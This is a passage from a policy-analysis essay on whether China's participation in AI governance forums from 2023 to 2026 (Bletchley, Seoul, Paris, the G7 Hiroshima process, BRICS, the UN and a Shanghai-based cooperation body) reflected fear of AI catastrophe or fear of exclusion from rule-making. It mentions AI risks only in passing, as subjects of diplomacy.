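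The official's worry doesn't seem to have been common among the delegates. Yu's long survey of their AI proposals does not include it. Most delegates wanted to use AI in industry or to overcome shortages of chips, data and skilled people. A computer scientist warned that China might be "sanctioned and suppressed" if it fell behind, but this was a fear of losing access to technology rather than of being left out of a forum. Zhou Hongyi, head of the internet security company Qihoo 360, questioned whether people could control very powerful AI and recommended that the state work with companies that sell AI security.

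By March 2024 Beijing had already done much of what the official recommended. It had attended the Bletchley summit, and its Global AI Governance Initiative supported talks on a UN institution. The proposal may have been meant to explain and extend existing policy. Schaefer treated it as a sign of a wider fear in the government. That is plausible, but one proposal by an unnamed local official is too little evidence of how widely officials shared that fear.

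### The argument, premise by premise

None of these authors sets out the whole argument in order, but together they make a case that runs roughly as follows:

1. The forums that meet first fix the rules.
2. States that were absent have to accept those rules later.
3. The rules can then justify denying technology to those states.
4. China should therefore attend every forum it can and press for the UN to take over.

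The history of the internet gives a good deal of support to the premise that early forums fix the rules. In 1998 the US government gave ICANN, a nonprofit in California, the job of managing internet names and addresses. At UN summits in 2003 and 2005, China and other countries tried to bring the system under governments' collective control, but they got only a yearly discussion forum with no power over the system. The US government ended its supervision of ICANN in 2016 without handing the job to the UN.

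Cybercrime is a less clear case. In *系统性困境与方向选择* (roughly, "Systemic predicament and choice of direction"), Cai and Zhang (2023) mention the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention as an example of cooperation led by the United States and Europe. China never joined. Russia later proposed a UN treaty, with China's support, and the General Assembly adopted one in December 2024. States outside the Budapest Convention got their own text, but it took more than twenty years and much of its list of crimes follows the Budapest model.

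The rules for AI may be harder to settle early. The Carnegie Endowment expected many overlapping institutions, none able to set the rules for everyone. Gu, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba and Tsinghua (2024) observed in a draft report, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* (roughly, "Global AI governance and the Chinese approach"), that governments were describing the problem in almost the same words. They thought this was because nobody had yet defined the main risks. A declaration written in such terms contains little that latecomers would have to accept.

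A state that is absent when rules are made must accept them only if others control something it needs. China kept its officials away from ICANN's committee of governments for most of the 2000s because of a dispute over Taiwan, but it kept using the common address system because Chinese websites would otherwise have been hard to reach from abroad. China has never had to accept foreign rules on online speech, however, because it filters the internet at its own border and runs its own platforms.

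An AI rule that let only today's leaders train the most powerful models would put latecomers in India's position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China had tested one in 1964, so it could still join with that status in 1992. India first tested in 1974 and has never had that status. A technical standard could also bind outsiders if foreign customers refused to buy AI systems that did not meet it. By contrast, China could have ignored a non-binding declaration on safety with few consequences.

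**Rules can justify technology denial.** Nuclear trade provides a strong precedent. After India's 1974 test, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on common export limits. India could buy very little foreign nuclear technology until the group granted it an exemption in 2008. China joined the group in 2004 and has since opposed India's admission, partly on the ground that India has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. So China has direct experience of how a group's members can use its rules against a country outside it.

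However, Washington did not need international AI rules to restrict chip sales in 2022. Cai and Zhang's own examples show the United States using domestic emergency laws and its trade blacklist against Chinese companies. International rules would matter mainly by persuading other governments to join in. Han, Zhou and Xu (2024), in *人工智能全球治理的现状、困境和中国路径* (roughly, "Global AI governance: current state, difficulties and China's path"), list the "weaponisation" of rules as a growing problem, along with the absence of most developing countries from the talks. The fear that rules would be used this way was reasonable for a country already under export controls, though in 2023 no AI forum had adopted a rule that denied China anything.

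**China should attend and press for the UN.** The advice to attend can be sound even if the premises are doubtful, because attending is cheap. Suppose that each of the three premises has an even chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all three are true is then

½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛.

If attending would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile as long as the burden is less than an eighth of what China would lose by being shut out. Sending a vice minister to a two-day summit is easily below that threshold. Chinese leaders could therefore have sent someone to every forum even if they thought exclusion was unlikely to hurt them much.

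The advice to press for the UN is harder to defend as a way of getting effective rules. Cai and Zhang wanted the UN to lead on cyberspace, but they admitted that its expert and working groups had stalled or produced little of substance. That slowness would suit a country that mainly wanted to stop its rivals from setting binding rules before it caught up. A government that feared an AI catastrophe would have more reason to worry about delay, and might prefer a small group of leading AI powers that included China. Lu and colleagues seem to have wanted both approaches, since they also proposed direct talks with Washington and London.

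An AI agency like the IAEA would also suit China because of how the IAEA fills its governing board. Its statute reserves some seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. Under a similar rule for AI, China would almost certainly get a seat, while most of the developing countries it claims to represent would have to compete for the rest.

### Could anyone afford to ignore China?

China may be too large for anyone to exclude for long. Cai and Zhang argued that a market of 1.067 billion internet users gives China bargaining power over the rules for cyberspace. Gu and colleagues thought, more generally, that international AI governance depended less on states' strategies than on the level of the technology and how deeply industries used it. If so, a country with strong models and many users will influence the rules even if it missed the early meetings.

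India's 2008 exemption supports this view, because the United States and others changed the rules for a large country they wanted as a partner and customer, though only after India had waited more than thirty years.

The size of China's market also gave it less leverage over AI in 2023 than over many other goods. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so Beijing could not threaten to shut it out. Chinese models were also behind, and even in July 2024 a Tsinghua scholar, Xiao Qian, wrote that China was still "following" in core AI capabilities. The objection became stronger as Chinese models improved and developers abroad could download them. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing a Chinese model in 2026, so by then a forum without China would have made rules for only some of the systems that worried its members.

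### How close the writers were to officials

SIIS tells its Chinese readers that its purpose is to serve Party and government decisions and to strengthen China's discourse power. Its report carries the usual disclaimer that the views are the authors' own, but an institute with that mission is unlikely to publish foreign policy views its sponsors would reject.

Officials did not necessarily get the idea from the scholars. Lu and colleagues treated the five principles in Zhang Jun's July speech to the Security Council as the full expression of China's values on AI governance. They did not mention the Global AI Governance Initiative, so they had probably finished writing before Xi announced it on 18 October. Their report and the Initiative both favour the UN and a stronger voice for developing countries, most likely because both drew on positions Beijing already held. The report is better evidence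 of the views an official could comfortably hold in 2023 than of what any official actually believed.

The agreement among these writers also means less than it seems to, because several of them worked together. Lu Chuanying of SIIS was also a fellow at CISS, which published Zhu and Su's paper. Xiao edited that paper and later reviewed the draft by Gu and colleagues. Zhang Luyao, a co-author of the SIIS report, is apparently also Cai's co-author. People who study international institutions for a living will also tend to see a new technology as a problem of who belongs to which institution.

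Still, the foreign-policy scholars made the complaint in Chinese and gave practical advice with it, so it was more than a message for foreigners. Like the Chinese scientists who warned of catastrophe, they had access to officials and seem to have meant what they wrote. The scholars' advice was much closer to what China did abroad, whereas no Chinese regulator adopted the scientists' main demands. That favours the exclusion reading somewhat, but joining forums was a much smaller commitment than paying for safety research or restricting Chinese companies.

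### After 2023

The fear of exclusion persisted as governments took up AI safety as a subject for international cooperation. Xiao (2024), in *AI全球治理,应追求“两翼齐飞”* (roughly, "Global AI governance should fly on both wings"), told Chinese readers that safety was only part of AI governance and did not belong to a "club of developed countries". Xiao noted that 78 per cent of Chinese respondents to a 2022 survey thought AI products did more good than harm, and concluded that the world was far from agreeing on what AI safety meant. Xiao also argued that the greatest danger for countries still catching up was failing to develop.

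In a draft released that summer, Gu and colleagues called loss of control and misuse the central international issues in governing frontier AI. They also wanted to guarantee the free movement of talent, capital and technology, along with "fair, non-discriminatory market access", which would benefit Alibaba as a seller of AI and cloud services.

In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, to which China did not belong. Before the meeting, *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (CISS, 2024) predicted that it would set a new direction for global AI governance. *Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024) said that China had deliberately stayed out of the network to keep its distance from Western-centred efforts to set norms, but ended by insisting that China "must not be excluded". If China chose to stay out, nobody had excluded it, so the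 paper's explanation looks like an attempt to save face. The paper also said that China was no longer just a follower of international rules and was becoming one of the countries that made them.

That confidence grew as there was less reason to expect strict Western rules that China would have to accept. By 2026 Washington had turned towards deregulation, the EU had eased parts of its AI law and Britain had put off legislation. Beijing still wanted the UN to be the main venue for AI governance, including for military AI. It repeated its support for multilateralism on military AI in a 2025 submission to the UN, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*.

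By 2026, some people in the American debate had the same worry about China. Wong (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, described Chinese diplomats promoting their country's role in UN frameworks for AI, and warned that a country can strengthen its technological lead by setting the standards. Lu and colleagues had made much the same argument about the United States in 2023.

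## The Bletchley Park summit: China's choice to attend

Some Chinese scholars wanted their government to help shape the rules for AI wherever countries discussed them. In autumn 2023 Britain invited China to a new forum, the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November. The summit dealt with the dangers of frontier AI, but the hosts wanted to reserve some sessions for their allies. China therefore had a reason to attend whether it feared the technology or being excluded.

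### The argument over the invitation

In June, as Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promoted the planned summit, his office would say only that it would invite like-minded countries. The Independent took this to mean that China would not be invited. Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the House of Commons defence committee, said China "absolutely" should be invited, because AI's dangers could grow without "total buy-in from the start".

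By September the government had decided to invite China. During a row over alleged Chinese spying in Parliament, HuffPost UK reported that James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, had argued that Britain couldn't protect its public from AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that it would not be safe to have one Chinese method of ensuring safety and another for the rest of the world. A week before the summit, Sunak said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

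China's presence also suited Britain's ambition to lead on AI governance. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) pointed out that several G7 leaders were staying away, so a Chinese delegation would give the summit more weight.

The loudest opposition came from Sunak's own party. Liz Truss, his predecessor, wrote that she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation to China and asked Sunak to cancel it. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that no reasonable person would expect it to abide by anything agreed at the summit (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*). Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said the government's stance "smells of appeasement". But Bob Seely, who had also pushed for a tougher line on China, welcomed the invitation. He accepted that China might find out what others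 were doing and then act as it liked, but he didn't want Britain to exclude it before discussions had started.

Japan objected too. Tokyo thought it was too early to include China before the G7 had reached its own agreement, according to a Nikkei report that the Global Times cited. Huw Roberts explained in *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection from the British defence think tank RUSI, that opponents of including China wanted to build consensus among like-minded countries first.

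Chinese scholars feared this sequence, in which a few rich democracies settle the terms and China joins later. The fear had some basis, since at least one G7 government wanted things to happen in that order. The dispute does not show whether the fear influenced anyone in Beijing.

### Whom Beijing sent

Chinese officials left their hosts unsure whether China would attend. On 26 October Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, said that China had accepted but that one had to "wait and see who actually turns up". Beijing still had not announced a delegate on the eve of the summit. Chatham House suspected that Beijing was keeping open the option of withdrawing late, particularly after the new US chip controls. If so, China's reasons for attending outweighed its anger about the controls.

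Commentators in Chinese state media treated China's attendance as a favour to Britain. In Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023), Shen Yi of Fudan University said the summit might lose all its significance if China stayed away. Qin An, a security specialist, responded to reports that Britain might bar Chinese officials from half of the summit by accusing "like-minded" countries of forming a "small circle" of US allies. China Daily's *AI summit not a tool to dictate high-tech rules* approved of the invitation, though its headline was a warning to the hosts.

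China could have badly feared exclusion and still delayed publicly accepting the invitation. Once it had been invited, it lost little by waiting, and the delay made it look sought after.

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. Wu had been an AI researcher at a leading Chinese university, so he could follow a technical discussion, but his ministry did not lead on China's rules for AI services. At a conference in Beijing that summer, he had said that ChatGPT would bring a "new industrial revolution". The summary of his remarks in CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* covers jobs, production, business models and the world economy. His background suited a meeting about AI, but he was not an obvious choice to discuss catastrophic risk.

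Concordia AI lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent among the other Chinese participants, along with its own chief executive, Brian Tse.

### What Wu said

Wu spoke at the opening session, where he shared a stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department had tightened the chip controls two weeks earlier. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) reports that he called for a system for testing AI according to its level of risk and said that countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Wu took both remarks almost word for word from Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, so they show that he kept to the official line but not that he or his ministry had thought further about the danger.

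Wu also said that countries of any size had "equal rights to develop and use AI", as Coulter, Sandle and James reported. Bill Drexel, a US think-tank analyst, told Henshall and Gordon that this alluded to the US chip controls. The paragraph of the Initiative that asserts these equal rights also attacks "exclusive groups", but Wu does not repeat that attack in either news report. Doing so would have been awkward, because the host had just resisted calls to exclude China.

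Wu's most revealing request was to "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms", wording he also took from the Initiative. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quotes it at length. The US company Meta also favoured open release, which lets anyone download and alter a model. Drexel noted that China benefits from open release, while some in the West were moving away from it for fear of misuse. Free foreign models were especially useful to Chinese developers, who had trouble getting the best chips or ChatGPT.

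Open release is risky because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Concordia AI described an experiment from that autumn by researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. They trained openly released models, some of them Chinese, on just 100 malicious examples. After the equivalent of an hour of training on one graphics chip, the models would produce harmful content while remaining useful for ordinary tasks.

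Zeng Yi, the Chinese scientist who had warned the Security Council of human extinction, took a more cautious view at Bletchley. He chaired a discussion of unpredictable advances in AI and reported the group's worries about open release, asking, "How can we ensure that it is not misused and abused?" He also wanted countries to link their new AI safety institutes in a network.

If misuse had been the Chinese government's main worry, it would probably have attached conditions to its call for open release. The call makes more sense as a request from a country that was behind and wanted access to technology. However, the open models of 2023 were weak by later standards, and someone could support releasing them while fearing stronger ones.

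Chinese media gave more space to representation in AI governance than to AI's dangers. *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023), in China Daily, mentions Wu's call for better risk management but also the wish to give the Global South more say. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reports that the delegation "promoted" Xi's Initiative and asked for an international mechanism open to all. It mentions neither the Bletchley Declaration nor human control. Xinhua's reporters may have filed early, but they were evidently more interested in China's own proposals than in the text China was signing.

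### What the Declaration commits its signatories to

The Bletchley Declaration warned that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and recognised that developers might fail to keep AI aligned with human intentions. China's own Initiative had mentioned only "unpredictable risks". China therefore signed a statement with stronger language than it had chosen for itself, though British officials had organised the drafting.

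In the text that the UK government published, the signatories agree to do four main things:

- identify the risks they have in common and build a shared scientific understanding of them;
- develop their own policies according to the level of risk, and work together "as appropriate";
- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety;
- meet again in 2024.

In the Bletchley Declaration, the signatories affirm that developers of unusually powerful AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only "encourage" them to be open about their plans. They did not agree to test any model, limit what developers may build or let anyone inspect a laboratory, and they set no deadline or penalty. Each country may also adapt its approach to its "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". China could therefore keep exempting unreleased models from its July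 rules on generative AI without breaking the Declaration. Because the signatories had promised so little, Truss's worry that Beijing would not keep its word mattered less than it might have.

The Declaration also contained much that China wanted, which could have been reason enough for Beijing to sign. The signatories promised to work through existing international forums, help developing countries build AI capacity and narrow the digital divide.

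Nearly every country at the summit signed the Bletchley Declaration. Gale and Xing reported that all of them did, but New Zealand seems to have been an exception. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo’s Participation* (2023) lists it as a participant, and it joined the Declaration only in October 2024. So a government could attend without signing, though a Chinese refusal would have attracted far more attention.

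The subject may also have made agreement easier. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall and Ray, 2023) suggests that "nebulous long-term risks" unite governments more readily than present problems such as election disinformation. That seems especially true of China, which could accept a warning about distant catastrophe far more easily than a statement on threats to democracy.

### The second day

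For the summit's second day, Thursday 2 November, Britain had planned for Sunak to host a small group with companies and experts while Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, led meetings of ministers. Forrest and Devlin reported that Chinese officials would not be invited to any of that day's meetings. Dowden was vaguer on Bloomberg TV on the Wednesday, saying that like-minded countries would hold some sessions together and that "it might not be appropriate for China to join".

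On the Thursday, Wu was absent from the official handshakes and the group photograph. Britain described those at Sunak's meeting as "a small group of like-minded senior representatives from governments around the world", and China was not on the list. At a news conference, a journalist asked Sunak why Britain had excluded China from the final day. He did not answer directly, but said the summit had achieved what he wanted, with China engaged in the process.

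The next day, however, China's science ministry told Reuters that Wu had been present on the Thursday. Reuters headlined its report *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. Asked why Wu had not featured in the public events, the ministry referred Reuters to the British organisers. A British spokesperson would not discuss individual countries' participation.

The two governments' statements are compatible. British officials listed the members of one group and declined to say who else had been at Bletchley, while the Chinese ministry did not say that Wu was in that group. He may have attended one of Donelan's ministerial meetings while Sunak met the companies elsewhere. This fits a South China Morning Post article, which says that Chinese officials came on both days but that the hosts did not invite them to one public meeting about AI's safety and security risks. But Hall and Ray say Wu attended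 closed-door meetings of government leaders, so he may have been more involved in the main talks than Britain wanted to admit.

Britain may have kept quiet for several reasons. The government was being criticised at home for inviting China, and it may have wanted to show unity with its allies. Reuters also mentioned protocol as a possible reason, since Wu was junior to others attending on the second day.

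The like-minded group produced the summit's most practical agreement. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and ten companies supported testing frontier models for dangers to national security and society, both before and after release. Governments would ensure that outsiders tested models built in their countries, work towards common testing methods and share results where it was safe. No Chinese company was among the ten, though Alibaba and Tencent attended the summit.

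Reuters reported that China did not back this agreement and that the science ministry would not explain why. Britain may simply not have asked China to join. The testing statement also did not name seventeen other countries that signed the Declaration, including India, Brazil and Switzerland, and it refers to cooperation among governments with "aligned interests". If China was not asked, its absence is not evidence of how much its leaders feared AI.

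China had no part in the new arrangement for testing models, but it was included in the scientific work to assess the dangers. On the second day, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead a report on what researchers knew about frontier AI. The UK government said the report's advisory panel would include representatives of the countries at the summit. All the countries attending welcomed the plan, according to a minister's statement in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin later served as senior advisers on the report.

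Beijing now had a good example of the exclusive groups it complained about, yet the science ministry did not use it. Its officials confirmed Wu's presence when a reporter asked and left the rest to Britain. They may have thought that a complaint would draw attention to a snub or spoil a diplomatic success. A year later, Singer observed in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (2024) that Chinese leaders had repeatedly praised Bletchley. In May 2025 the two governments held talks on AI in Beijing, which officials from China's economic planning agency and internet regulator attended (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

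### What attendance can prove

Sheehan regards China's attendance and signature as significant but not as proof that its top leaders put real emphasis on AI safety. By signing, Beijing secured its place in the discussion, whether or not its leaders shared the concerns in the text.

Attendance, like a signature, is weak evidence of a government's motives. If a government afraid of dangerous AI and one afraid only of exclusion were each, hypothetically, 90 per cent likely to attend, China's presence would not favour either explanation.

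A government that feared neither frontier AI risk nor exclusion from global AI governance might still attend for trade or prestige. If it would do so 60 per cent of the time, and a government with either fear would attend 90 per cent of the time, the fearful government is one and a half times as likely to attend. On these numbers, China's attendance is weak evidence that its government had at least one of these fears.

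Wu's rank is slightly more informative. A government that expected a catastrophe soon would probably have sent someone who could make commitments for several ministries, which a vice minister of science could not. A government desperate for a seat would also have had reason to send someone well known. Relations with Britain were poor, the hosts had been ambivalent about the invitation, and Joe Biden and Emmanuel Macron did not come either. Sending Wu mostly suggests that Beijing thought the summit worth attending but not worth a senior leader's time.

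Wu's speech points more clearly to a wish for access and representation than to fear of catastrophic risk. A government worried about either AI risk or exclusion would have repeated the official phrase about human control. But Wu's requests for open release, equal rights and a bigger role for developing countries would have served China even if AI posed no catastrophic danger.

An offer from China would have been much stronger evidence of concern. Wu could have invited foreign experts to help test Chinese models, for example, or announced that Chinese companies would publish safety policies. Seven Western companies had published theirs before the summit, though in response to a British initiative that may not have reached Chinese firms. None of the accounts of Bletchley mentions such an offer from Wu.

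### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

China's record at the next three summits gives more to work with, because it did not sign everything.

| Document | Main subject | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley statement on testing, November 2023 | Testing of frontier models | Not in the group | In the group |
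| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Not in the group | Signed |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Severe risks and how to recognise them | Attended but did not sign | Signed |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Declined |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Spreading the benefits of AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in May 2024. The leaders who met online on the first day represented the same ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley. China took part only in the ministers' meeting the next day and did not sign the statement in which 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on defining the point at which a model's risks become severe. Their examples included models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models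 that could evade human oversight.

Neither reading easily explains why China did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement. If Beijing was worried about catastrophe, it should have preferred this statement to the Bletchley Declaration, because it was more specific about the dangers and still not binding. If it feared exclusion, it had the same reason to sign that Sheehan gives for its signature at Bletchley. Perhaps Beijing disliked building on a declaration from a group that had left it out, or felt by then that its place was secure enough to refuse. Either explanation suggests that Beijing cared at least as much about who ran the process as about the danger under discussion.

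In February 2025 Xi sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier, to the Paris summit as his special representative. The French hosts had shifted the focus from catastrophic risk to investment, public benefit and wider access to AI. China signed the closing statement, while the United States and Britain refused. Britain's government said the text did not do enough on global governance or national security. Beijing sent a much more senior official to Paris than to Bletchley, although the Paris summit focused less on catastrophic risk. Better relations with France and China's confidence after the success of DeepSeek's models that winter may partly explain the difference, but fear of dangerous AI does not.

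At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, China and the United States were among the more than eighty countries that endorsed the declaration. The declaration was voluntary and mostly about sharing the benefits of AI, so China's endorsement is even weaker evidence of concern about AI risk than its signature at Bletchley.

Chinese companies went further than their government at Seoul. Sheehan reported that Zhipu AI was the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The companies promised to publish, before the Paris summit, the level at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Outsiders could check whether companies kept these commitments, unlike those in the Bletchley Declaration, and the Chinese signatories had still not kept them when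 AI Frontiers reviewed them. Zhipu also had a commercial reason to sign, since the pledge put a young Chinese company on the same list as OpenAI and Google.

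## Other forums: where China was absent and what it proposed

Bletchley was one of several forums where governments discussed AI in 2023. China belonged to some of the others, could have joined a few more, and had no seat in the rest.

| Forum | Date | China's standing | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles; Global Partnership on AI | 2019; 2020 | Not a member of either body | Endorsed the principles through the G20; never joined the partnership |
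| Hague conference on military AI | February 2023 | Invited | Attended and signed the closing statement |
| US declaration on military AI | February 2023, revised in November | Free to endorse it | Did not endorse it |
| G7 Hiroshima process | From May 2023 | Not a member | Published its own principles in October |
| BRICS study group on AI | August 2023 | Member | Xi announced the group |
| UN advisory body on AI | October 2023 | Two Chinese experts among 39 members | Backed a leading role for the UN |
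| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley | November 2023 | Invited, but not to every meeting | Signed the declaration |
| Official talks with the United States | Agreed in November 2023 | One of two parties | Agreed to hold them |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | December 2023 | One vote among 193 | Abstained |

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN's advisory body, examined participation in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles, the Bletchley Declaration and the ministers' statement from Seoul. The seven G7 members had joined all of them, while 118 countries, more than half the world's countries, had joined none. China had joined two, the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration. Its complaint of exclusion therefore had a basis in fact, though a weaker one than that of the countries that had joined none.

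### The Hiroshima process

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima process in May 2023 to discuss generative AI and report by the end of the year. They asked their ministers to work with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, two other bodies China did not belong to, and wanted governance in line with their "shared democratic values".

On 30 October the G7 published eleven principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies building the most advanced systems. Under the code, developers should test a model for dangers before release, with help from outsiders, and watch for misuse afterwards. The listed dangers include help with biological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Companies should also publish what their systems can and cannot do, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

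No Chinese rule from 2023 covered catastrophic risk in as much detail as the G7 code. China could have adopted the code's tests without joining the G7, but it could hardly have endorsed the whole code, under which companies should also avoid undermining democratic values.

China did not respond directly to the AI plan. After the May summit, its foreign ministry summoned Japan's ambassador to protest the G7's statements on Taiwan, Xinjiang and economic coercion. If officials were already alarmed about being left out of AI rules, they could easily have said so then, but they had more serious complaints that week.

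China responded indirectly over the following months, with a BRICS group in August and the Global AI Governance Initiative in October. By chance, the UN issued the Initiative as a General Assembly document the same day the G7 published its code.

In May 2024 Japan started a "Friends Group" for governments that supported the Hiroshima principles, and nearly fifty countries and regions joined at the outset. Chinese scholars had feared this sequence of events. But members took on no legal duties and companies could still ignore the code, so China lost very little beyond some discourse power by being left out of the Hiroshima process.

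### The BRICS study group

Xi told the BRICS summit in Johannesburg on 23 August 2023 that the members had agreed to set up an AI study group soon. The members would exchange information, guard against risks together and develop "governance frameworks and standards with broad-based consensus". Huang describes the group as an alternative for the Global South to Western efforts that mostly involved rich, AI-producing countries.

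It was a modest alternative. It was based in the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, a research network concerned with subjects such as 5G, and seems to have published nothing comparable to the Hiroshima code. BRICS was also an awkward bloc to set against Western groups, because India and Brazil both belonged to the Global Partnership on AI and signed the Bletchley Declaration. India had helped to found the partnership and hosted its summit that December.

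The group still gave Xi something to announce before the G7 had finished its work, and it gave China a forum that no Western government could exclude it from. When BRICS leaders issued a full statement on AI governance in July 2025, they put the UN rather than BRICS at the centre.

### One state, one vote

China's preference for the UN is partly a matter of arithmetic. Each of the 193 members of the General Assembly has one vote. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, lists 134 members, including China:

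134 ÷ 193 ≈ 69 per cent.

The Assembly requires a two-thirds majority on its most important questions and a simple majority on the rest. The coalition could therefore pass almost anything if all its members voted together, whereas the G7 countries have only seven votes.

Developing countries can win votes in the UN General Assembly without voting as a single bloc, which they rarely do. In December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start drafting the UN cybercrime treaty, despite opposition from the United States and the EU. The same proposal would have failed in the G7 or the OECD.

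Huang points out that championing equal access to AI also lets Beijing win favour among developing countries while pushing back against US chip controls. The Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations, so China can gain this support without taking on duties that its companies would have to meet.

These advantages would attract a government that feared exclusion, because nobody can leave China out of the UN, but they would equally attract one that felt secure and wanted to lead.

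China had a smaller part in the secretary-general's advisory body. Guterres appointed its members as individuals, including two from China, Zeng Yi and the law scholar Zhang Linghan. In the body's interim report of December 2023, the members listed the functions that global AI governance should perform but did not yet recommend an international agency to perform them.

### The UN from 2024 to 2026

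The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI by consensus in 2024. The United States drafted the March resolution, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China was among its more than 120 co-sponsors. China drafted the July resolution, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which had more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States.

China supported the March resolution even though its rival had written it, which is some evidence against the idea that China cared only about who was in charge. But the vote took place in China's preferred venue, and supporting the resolution didn't require China to do anything difficult. China's own resolution was about access and called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which is easy to read as a criticism of export controls.

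In August 2025 the Assembly created two permanent bodies that the advisory group had recommended. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who will publish yearly assessments of AI's risks and opportunities. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all member states, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither deals with military AI or can make binding rules.

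China backed both bodies, while the United States turned against the whole approach and by November 2026 was, by choice, the most conspicuous absentee from the widest forums. A White House official told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Donald Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation at a summit in Shenzhen that November.

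### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Asia Society notes that Xi promoted it in person that November at the meeting of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. Twenty-nine countries signed the organisation's founding agreement on 16 July 2026.

The World AI Cooperation Organization will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua does not mention any power to test models or investigate accidents.

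AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian states. None of the members named in these reports belongs to the G7. The organisation has 29 members, about 15 per cent of the UN's membership, and is for now smaller than the Hiroshima Friends Group.

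Xi called the AI cooperation organization China's answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres, who attended the signing, described it as a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and said that every nation needed a seat at the table. His presence makes it harder to dismiss the organization as a rival to the UN, though governments will have to decide how much effort to give each.

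Huang warned in 2023 that the world would be worse off if developing countries had a voice only in forums where China had undue influence. An organisation that China proposed and hosts could become such a forum, particularly if rich democracies stay out. Whether it does will depend largely on its budget and voting rules.

### Military AI

China's conduct on military AI is the least consistent with a simple fear of exclusion. At the Hague conference in February 2023, Tan Jian, China's ambassador to the Netherlands, urged countries not to seek "absolute military advantage and hegemony" through AI and to work through the UN. China then joined more than 60 other countries in signing a short call for responsible military use of AI, which let each country develop its own policies.

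At the same conference, the United States announced a separate declaration on military AI, and it relaunched a revised version in November. Endorsing states say they will have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems rigorously and keep the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a study for a US nuclear weapons laboratory, counts 55 endorsers, which do not include China.

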